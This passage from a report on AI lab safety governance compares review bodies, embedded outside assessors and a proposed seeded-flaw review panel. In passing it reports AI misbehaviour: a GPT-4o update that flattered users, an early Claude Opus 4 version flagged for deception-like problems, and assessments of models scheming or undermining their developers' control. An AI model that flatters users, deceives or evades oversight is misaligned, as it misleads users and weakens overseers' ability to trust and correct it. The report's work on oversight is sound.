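| Who can overrule them | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions | Board | The framework doesn't say |
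| Who appoints the advisers | Trust must approve outside reviewers | Company leaders, for one-year terms | The framework doesn't say |
| What happens to dissent | Written staff feedback goes to the people who decide, then to the board and Trust | Company documents the group's reasoning, with no rule about minority views | The framework doesn't say |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who hold no shares in the company, to choose some of its directors.

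Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the process in the most detail. Every three to six months, staff experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models. Other employees comment on its weaknesses, and the draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two officials decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release, then send the report and comments to the board and the Trust.

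An objection at Anthropic can reach the board even if the chief executive disagrees with it, whereas in 1973 an Israeli lieutenant's warning got no further than his superior. But Anthropic's policy doesn't require anyone to answer an objection, and fewer people now see all the evidence. Until July 2026 the company had to share the complete report with everyone who had regular clearance, but now it only has to share it with at least 200 employees. It says some of the information is too sensitive to share widely as the company grows. Claude, the company's own model, also reviewed the risk assessment in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, though models tend to miss their own errors.

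Anthropic employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose between recipients, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. But a reviewer who thinks the company followed every step and still reached the wrong verdict has no breach to report. The yearly outside audit has the same limit, since it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. Staff at the US nuclear regulator, by contrast, can challenge a decision itself through the agency's procedure for differing professional opinions.

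Anthropic also holds its outside reviewers to stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the people who make the decisions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there, while the chief executive is a founder who owns shares.

The safety committee of OpenAI's board has the clearest power to halt a release, under agreements that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever done so (*Who is Zico Kolter?*, 2025). The power may influence executives even if the committee never uses it, but outsiders can't tell whether it does without a record.

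Google DeepMind's councils can approve or reject a response to a dangerous capability. On paper, that is more power than the other two labs give to a group. Senior insiders led the councils in 2025. Co-founder Shane Legg headed the AGI Safety Council, and the chief operating officer co-chaired another. Their seniority helps the councils get things done, but it also means some of the people judging a plan have a large stake in its success.

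### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did, and to stopping if its safeguards weren't ready. The company dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

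The new policy requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are as good. In any other situation, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

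The new policy leaves more to judgment. Under the old one, people already had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote on its policy page that ruling out that a model had crossed the AI research threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". But if people decided that a model had crossed a threshold, the consequence was fixed. Now executives also have to judge what competitors are about to build and how safe it will be, and Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information.

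The company could use its argument about competitors to justify releasing any model, but the rewritten policy includes a check. The board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if comparisons with other developers play a major role in a decision to go ahead, though somebody still has to decide what counts as major. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this requirement among the policy's additional oversight commitments.

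Whether a safety threshold has been met can depend heavily on interpretation. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published its assessment that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold for speeding up AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Zinner points out that these statements can both be true, since the first is about a model and the second is about the company. The policy allows this because it counts expected as well as observed progress.

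However, the policy's rules on delays and compulsory outside review apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold but none of its released models has, it's unclear whether those rules apply yet. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes such judgment calls, and so decides when the officer's own decisions start to receive stricter review.

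### Warnings that labs followed or ignored

OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of overruling its reviewers. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly "off" before the release. OpenAI released the update anyway, because automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it, and began to withdraw it three days later. The company called the release the wrong decision and promised to treat concerns about behaviour as a reason to block future releases, even when test results look good.

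The testers had no metric to support their doubts, a difficulty that Ali's interviewees also described. OpenAI's mistake was understandable, because testers must often feel that something is slightly off when nothing is wrong. But a few more days of testing would have had little downside, and the testers didn't have the authority to require it.

The following month, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, had advised against using an early version of Claude Opus 4, inside or outside the company. Anthropic said it had seen similar problems in its own tests and had largely fixed them before it released a later version. Anthropic appears to have followed the advice, though it might have fixed the model anyway. Apollo had not given the same advice about the version released to the public.

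Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

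METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so the lab seems to have taken at least some of the criticism seriously. A panel that only voted on whether the model was safe would have recorded agreement and missed the more useful finding that the method might fail on a more dangerous model. But METR published its review in May, three months after Anthropic released the model, so the review couldn't have affected the decision to release it. Anthropic says it will try to get outside reviews finished before its board and Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

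### Outside assessors with employee access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring embedded assessors into Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

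| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Whatever OpenAI agrees that each assessment needs, such as unreleased models, training data and talks with researchers |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
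| What the lab can remove | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, which can include the evidence for a conclusion |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can ask for delays |

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) is the source for most of the Anthropic terms. It gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design as examples of what the company can remove. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR's six researchers as they would with colleagues.

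OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities for that examination. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than a reviewer's.

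Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that access limited to agreed questions falls short of what Altman promised. He also quotes a rule that could matter a lot, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If an engineer mentions that the team rushed a test, and no document shows it, OpenAI can keep that out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so a careful reader would know that something was missing but not what it was.

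Anthropic's redactions have already affected what the public can learn about the company. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed five passages that Anthropic had removed from a report on whether a model might sabotage its work, and thought publishing them would have told the public little more about the risk. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

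That is a sensible reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, say which kinds of evidence were missing and explain whether its findings depended on them. But for that assessment Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, which is much broader than the right it announced for the embedded team. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could support more than one interpretation, so an outsider can't check whether METR read it correctly. The public has to rely more on the assessor's judgment and independence when a lab removes more evidence.

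Both labs chose their own assessors, as the factories in Gujarat did before researchers assigned their auditors at random. Unlike those auditors, METR accepts no payment for this work, only access and free use of the models (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*), but it depends on labs for that access.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges thinks that the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has. The last objection is the strongest. Anthropic compares the arrangement to government examiners working inside large banks, but a bank can't remove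 its examiners. The concern about social ties is also reasonable, although METR's criticism of the February Risk Report suggests that those ties haven't stopped it from speaking critically.

Anthropic's other main choice for embedded evaluation is Accenture, a consulting firm. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture has far more staff than METR and doesn't depend on Anthropic to survive. But it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that alarmed those businesses could cost it sales. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

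Embedded assessors can have independence and good access but no authority. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns. OpenAI's pilots are too short to count as continuous assessment. An assessor who stays only six weeks may also miss the decisions that matter, as a reviewer brought in after a release does.

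### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first (The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026)). The organisers also cited the company's decision to drop its commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute, whose chair Max Tegmark signed the statement, criticised Anthropic for the same race (Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026)).

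The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so nobody could have predicted their verdict from their views on AI risk. Team B's report on the Soviet Union, by contrast, was predictable from its members' views. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but these weren't independent reviews, because the signers were all responding to the same text and few of them can have seen Anthropic's internal evidence. The statement is better evidence that Anthropic has lost some people's trust than that any particular model is dangerous.

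Twelve days later Amodei published an essay that works as a reply, whether or not he intended it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He also announced in the essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

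The pause counts in favour of letting executives use their judgment, since they chose caution when the company had just sold shares to the public. But it only partly answers the charge of racing, because a company can stop releasing models and still use stronger ones in its own research, where AI would speed up AI development. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also decide when the safeguards have caught up.

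## How could a lab select, arrange and test a safety review panel?

Suppose a lab's board wants a panel to examine every major release before the chief executive decides on it. The lab keeps a pool of 12 reviewers, some staff and some outsiders, and sends each release to three of them. The table lists the steps of one possible design and the support for each.

"Direct evidence" means researchers have measured whether the step predicts or improves people's performance at work. "Analogy" means they have tested something similar in a different setting, and "argument" means the case for the step rests on reasoning. None of the research took place in an AI lab.

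| Step | Support | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work sample with seeded flaws | Direct evidence | Work samples predict performance in many jobs |
| Structured interview | Direct evidence | Interview scores predict later job ratings |
| Values question kept apart from questions of fact | Argument | Shared factual beliefs could make reviewers miss the same flaws |
| Members from different professions | Analogy | Slightly better results in mixed research teams |
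| Members with different beliefs about risk | Analogy | Wikipedia editors and journal reviewers |
| Written judgments before discussion | Analogy | Experiments on conformity |
| Recorded dissent with a required answer | Argument | An objection can't simply disappear |
| Protected appointments | Analogy | Pollution auditors in Gujarat |
| Fixed terms | Argument | Nobody can drop a reviewer early for an unwelcome finding |

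### Choosing the reviewers

For the work sample, candidates read a 20-page risk report containing eight seeded flaws. The lab can base these on real mistakes, such as the miscounted answer and the reliance on a weak survey that METR found in Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR also thought the report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. The lab could invent new flaws of all three types and leave out something important, such as a failed test. Candidates should also read a second report with no seeded flaws, so that the lab can count false alarms. The instructions should ask for every serious problem, because some journal reviewers seem to stop once they have found enough to reject a paper.

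Some candidates will want to run the report through an AI model. The lab could give everyone the same model and plant flaws that the model misses, since those are the flaws the lab most needs people to find.

Eight flaws are too few to rank candidates precisely. If one candidate finds 40% of flaws on average and another finds 60%, the better one will score higher 72% of the time, and they will tie 14% of the time. The test can still help with a hiring decision, especially alongside a structured interview, but a lab shouldn't reject someone over a difference of one flaw. In the interview, two people should score each answer separately, and one question should test how candidates revise an estimate when they receive new evidence.

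A different interviewer asks about values, and could ask about a time when the candidate reported something unwelcome even though doing so hurt them. The lab uses the answer only to rule out people who seem unwilling to do this, because ranking candidates by commitment would reward those who are best at appearing committed.

Candidates also write down their factual beliefs, such as how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how soon AGI might arrive. Nobody reads these answers until the lab has decided who is qualified. The lab then uses them to form panels whose members disagree. Someone who hears that the lab is short of sceptics could still pretend to be one, but that wouldn't help an unqualified candidate get onto the list.

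### Arranging the panel

For a model with possible biological risks, the panel might consist of a virologist who used to assess weapons programmes for a government, a security engineer from a bank and a statistician who designs clinical trials. Their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe might range from under 1% to 20%. Someone outside the product team picks the panel by lot from pool members with the right expertise, so managers can't choose lenient reviewers.

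All three get the same evidence. Before they talk to each other or see an AI model's review, each writes down the flaws they found and how likely they think the release is to have a serious flaw. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach. Six outsiders examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, each reading it alone before the group discussed it. Barrett and colleagues recommend this order from experience, as a way to avoid groupthink, but they didn't compare it with any other order.

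The people responsible for the release must answer each objection in writing within, say, three working days. The reviewer then writes whether the answer settles the objection, and if it doesn't, the board receives both texts. Anthropic's policy doesn't require such an answer. A required answer could become a formality, so it should specify what evidence would show that the objection is right. The lab should also record every objection and return to it later to learn how often the objectors were right.

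Reviewers serve for three years and can't serve a second term, so they have no reason to please whoever would reappoint them. The board sets their pay. Only the board can remove them, and it must state its reason. Staff reviewers should know before they start which job they will return to. Otherwise a future manager could influence them almost as much as a current one. The drawback is that the lab may have to keep a weak reviewer for three years, and good reviewers will have to leave when they have only just learned how its systems work.

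### What the panel would catch in 100 releases

Suppose that five of a lab's next 100 releases have a serious flaw. Each reviewer flags 40% of the flawed releases and 10% of the sound ones, and the panel flags a release if any reviewer does.

| Arrangement | Flawed releases caught, of 5 | Sound releases wrongly flagged, of 95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 | 3.0 | 18 |
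| Three independent reviewers | 3.9 | 26 |
| Three independent reviewers and a good second stage | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Making the reviewers independent catches about one more flawed release and adds about eight false alarms. The panel then flags about 30 releases, of which only four are flawed. Executives will soon start to discount warnings that are usually wrong, so the lab needs a second stage to separate the real flaws from the false alarms.

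The second stage should check the particular objection raised in the first. It is usually easier to confirm that a dose is wrong by a factor of ten than to notice the error in a long report. If a fourth reviewer with the same skill instead has to read each flagged release and find the flaw without being told the objection, that reviewer will confirm only 40% of the correct flags. The lab will then catch 1.6 flawed releases, fewer than one reviewer would have caught alone. The checker needs the original test transcripts, the power to order a test again, and a manager who isn't responsible for the release.

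To beat a single reviewer on both counts, the second stage has to keep more than 51% of the correct flags and dismiss more than 63% of the false ones. The last row of the table assumes that it makes the right decision on 90% of each. That may be realistic when a flag is about a wrong number, but not when it is about whether a 16-hour exercise resembles a weapons programme. No check can settle such a dispute quickly, so it should go to the board as an open question about how much risk to accept.

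About one flawed release in the 100 gets no flag from any reviewer, so it never reaches the second stage. The lab can reduce that number only with better reviewers, more reviewers, or reviewers who notice different things.

### How other organisations use seeded tests

A lab making ten major releases a year would take a decade to reach 100, and it might never learn which five were flawed, so it can't judge its panel by waiting for results. Breast screening has a milder version of this problem. In richer countries, only about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and *Look how far we have come* explains that it can take several years of records to tell whether someone reads the X-rays well.

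Britain's breast screening programme therefore tests its readers twice a year on sets of 60 cases, many of them difficult. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes an extra set introduced in 2021 to reduce needless recalls (false alarms). Test scores seem to reflect how well readers perform in practice. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their screening work. Readers who detected many cancers in practice had higher test scores than those who both missed more cancers and recalled more healthy women.

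Airports test screeners during normal work with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the software immediately reveals whether it had added the item. If it had, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added image, in case there is a real threat. A lab that seeds flaws in a real risk report should likewise reveal them as soon as reviewers have submitted their written judgments, and base the release decision on the clean version.

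Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the item. This is good evidence that seeded tests can identify people who are better at finding real threats, but finding a gun in an image is a very different task from finding a flaw in an argument.

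The scores were less useful for estimating how many threats screeners would catch. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a higher share of the projected ones, perhaps because some projected images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic. The airport's system also didn't record false alarms in a usable form, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score.

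The crime laboratory in Houston goes further and hides the tests completely. A quality division separate from the analysts creates mock cases with invented suspects and real street addresses, then submits them through the police property room. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 of these cases between 2015 and 2018 and recognised only 51 as tests. Hiding the tests matters because people may take more care when they know someone is checking. The paper cites a 1977 study in which crime laboratories made more errors of both kinds on hidden tests than on open ones.

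Reviewers can also avoid errors by not giving a definite answer. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, describe 51 mock cases in which Houston's examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never wrongly matched two items or wrongly ruled out a match. But they called 74% of comparisons inconclusive when the items came from different guns, and 31% when they came from the same gun. The laboratory counted all the inconclusive answers as satisfactory, partly because it had made some of the cases difficult on purpose. A safety reviewer who always asked for more testing could also have no recorded errors, so an AI lab should count those requests separately.

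Easy tests also produce low error rates. Firearms examiners usually make errors on 1% or less of the comparisons in a widely used commercial test, and the head of the company that sells it has acknowledged that customers have pressed for easier tests. In 2023 the company sent out a harder set, in which none of the bullets matched the sample. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, calculate that examiners wrongly declared a match in 19% of the difficult comparisons. They recommend using comparisons that vary in difficulty and scoring every answer, including "inconclusive".

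### How many seeded cases a test needs

Suppose a lab wants to show that one reviewer, who finds 60% of flaws, is better than another, who finds 40%. It accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference between two equally good reviewers, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of seeded cases that each must judge is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

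so the lab needs about 95 for each reviewer. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If each case takes a day, this is 19 weeks of work per reviewer, without counting any sound documents for measuring false alarms. Waiting for real flaws would be hopeless, since at five per 100 releases it would take 1,900 releases to produce 95.

If the lab put eight flaws in each document, it would probably need far fewer than 95 documents. It would still need more than the 12 that could hold 95 flaws, because results from the same document aren't independent. For example, a reviewer who is tired that day may miss all eight flaws.

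A different calculation from the airport data gives a similar number. Psychologists call a test reliable if differences in people's scores mostly reflect real differences between them rather than luck. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that real differences between screeners accounted for 70% of the variation in scores. They consider this enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the individual. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average. By the standard formula they used, a test of 20 images would have a reliability of only about 0.3. A lab that gave its reviewers 20 seeded reports a year and dismissed the lowest scorer would be acting mostly on luck, unless its reviewers differ much more in skill than airport screeners do.

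Testing procedures is more practical. If each of the 12 reviewers judges eight seeded documents with a checklist and eight without, the lab has 96 results for each method and can compare them, as long as it assigns documents to the methods at random. Every reviewer uses both methods, so differences in skill largely cancel out. A test of this size can detect only large improvements. Showing that a checklist raises detection from 40% to 50% would take about 385 results for each method, or 32 documents per reviewer with the checklist and 32 without, so several labs would probably have to share their results.

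The lab can use the same documents to test whether panels with mixed professions or beliefs miss fewer flaws than uniform ones. If all 12 reviewers read each document separately, the lab can work out afterwards what each of the 220 possible panels of three would have caught. It shouldn't simply appoint the three people with the best combined score, because that score will be partly luck.

American laboratories that read cervical smears have also argued about whether to test people or the process. The rules required pathologists to pass an individual test, which had only ten slides in its basic form. In *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006) speak for professional bodies that wanted to test whole laboratories instead, because colleagues normally consult each other about difficult slides. These bodies represented the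 people taking the test, so they had an interest in making it less threatening, but their argument is sound.

They also had evidence that expert answer keys can be unreliable. In one programme, three experienced pathologists had agreed on each slide, yet more than half the slides they considered unreadable failed when the programme checked them against other participants' answers. A lab should therefore test its seeded flaws on several reviewers first. It should also investigate any unexpected objection before calling it a false alarm, because the reviewer may have found a real flaw the lab missed.

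### Practical objections

Qualified people are scarce. METR has about 35 staff and offers up to $503,000 a year, but its founder, Beth Barnes, says that its main limit is talent rather than money, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). A lab will probably fail to find 12 people with METR's experience, but the panel doesn't need 12 specialists in AI evaluation. Some of the six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's argument had never worked on that kind of document, and each spent about a day a week on it. A statistician or a biosecurity official might accept a part-time role like that without leaving their profession. The lab should still leave a seat empty rather than give it to someone who does badly on the work sample, since a weak reviewer raises false alarms and catches few real problems.

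Barrett and colleagues used only public documents to find a serious weakness in Google DeepMind's argument that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. They replied that a single faulty software update from the company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 without any stealth. But secrecy limited what they could find. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the argument when it decided to release the model, or exactly which safeguards it assumed. Outside panel members therefore need the same access as staff, under a confidentiality agreement, as METR's team has at Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

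Outside members should also take part automatically. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report but had not.

Sceptics may also not look hard for flaws they don't expect to find. Visual search experiments support this worry, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. They found more of the Ts, without more false alarms, when the researchers added displays that always contained one and told them afterwards whether they had been right. Seeded flaws could help a sceptical reviewer in the same way. A reviewer who thinks one real plan in 1,000 is flawed has little reason to spend another evening checking, but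 has a good reason if one document in ten contains a seeded flaw.

That only works if the seeded flaws resemble the real ones. When the students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. Eye tracking showed that they had become better at directing their attention and didn't inspect more of each display. So if a lab seeds mostly arithmetic errors, its reviewers may get better at spotting those without getting better at noticing that an experiment tested the wrong thing.

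Reviewers may also come to recognise the test documents. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores rose over the four years, and the number of images needed to reach a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year. A lab should never reuse a document for hiring once many candidates have seen it. To test serving reviewers, it could do as Houston does and mix seeded documents into their normal work, at about 5% of the total, the rate Neuman and colleagues report for firearms cases. Hiding these documents will be harder in a lab, where everyone knows which model is about to launch, so they will probably have to be routine ones, such as plans for a safeguard or an internal test.

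Finally, review takes time. The outside review of Google DeepMind's argument took about four months of one person's work, or roughly three weeks if all six reviewers had worked full-time. The reviewers spent part of that time reconstructing information that a lab could have given them. The panel can also start before the final test results arrive, by reviewing the design of the tests and the reasoning that will connect the results to a decision. If the second stage takes three working days for each flagged release, it adds about 90 working days over 100 releases, and the 70 releases without a flag aren't delayed. A lab in a close race may still resent losing three days over a false alarm, but the delay would be worth it if the panel catches two more seriously flawed releases than a single reviewer would have.
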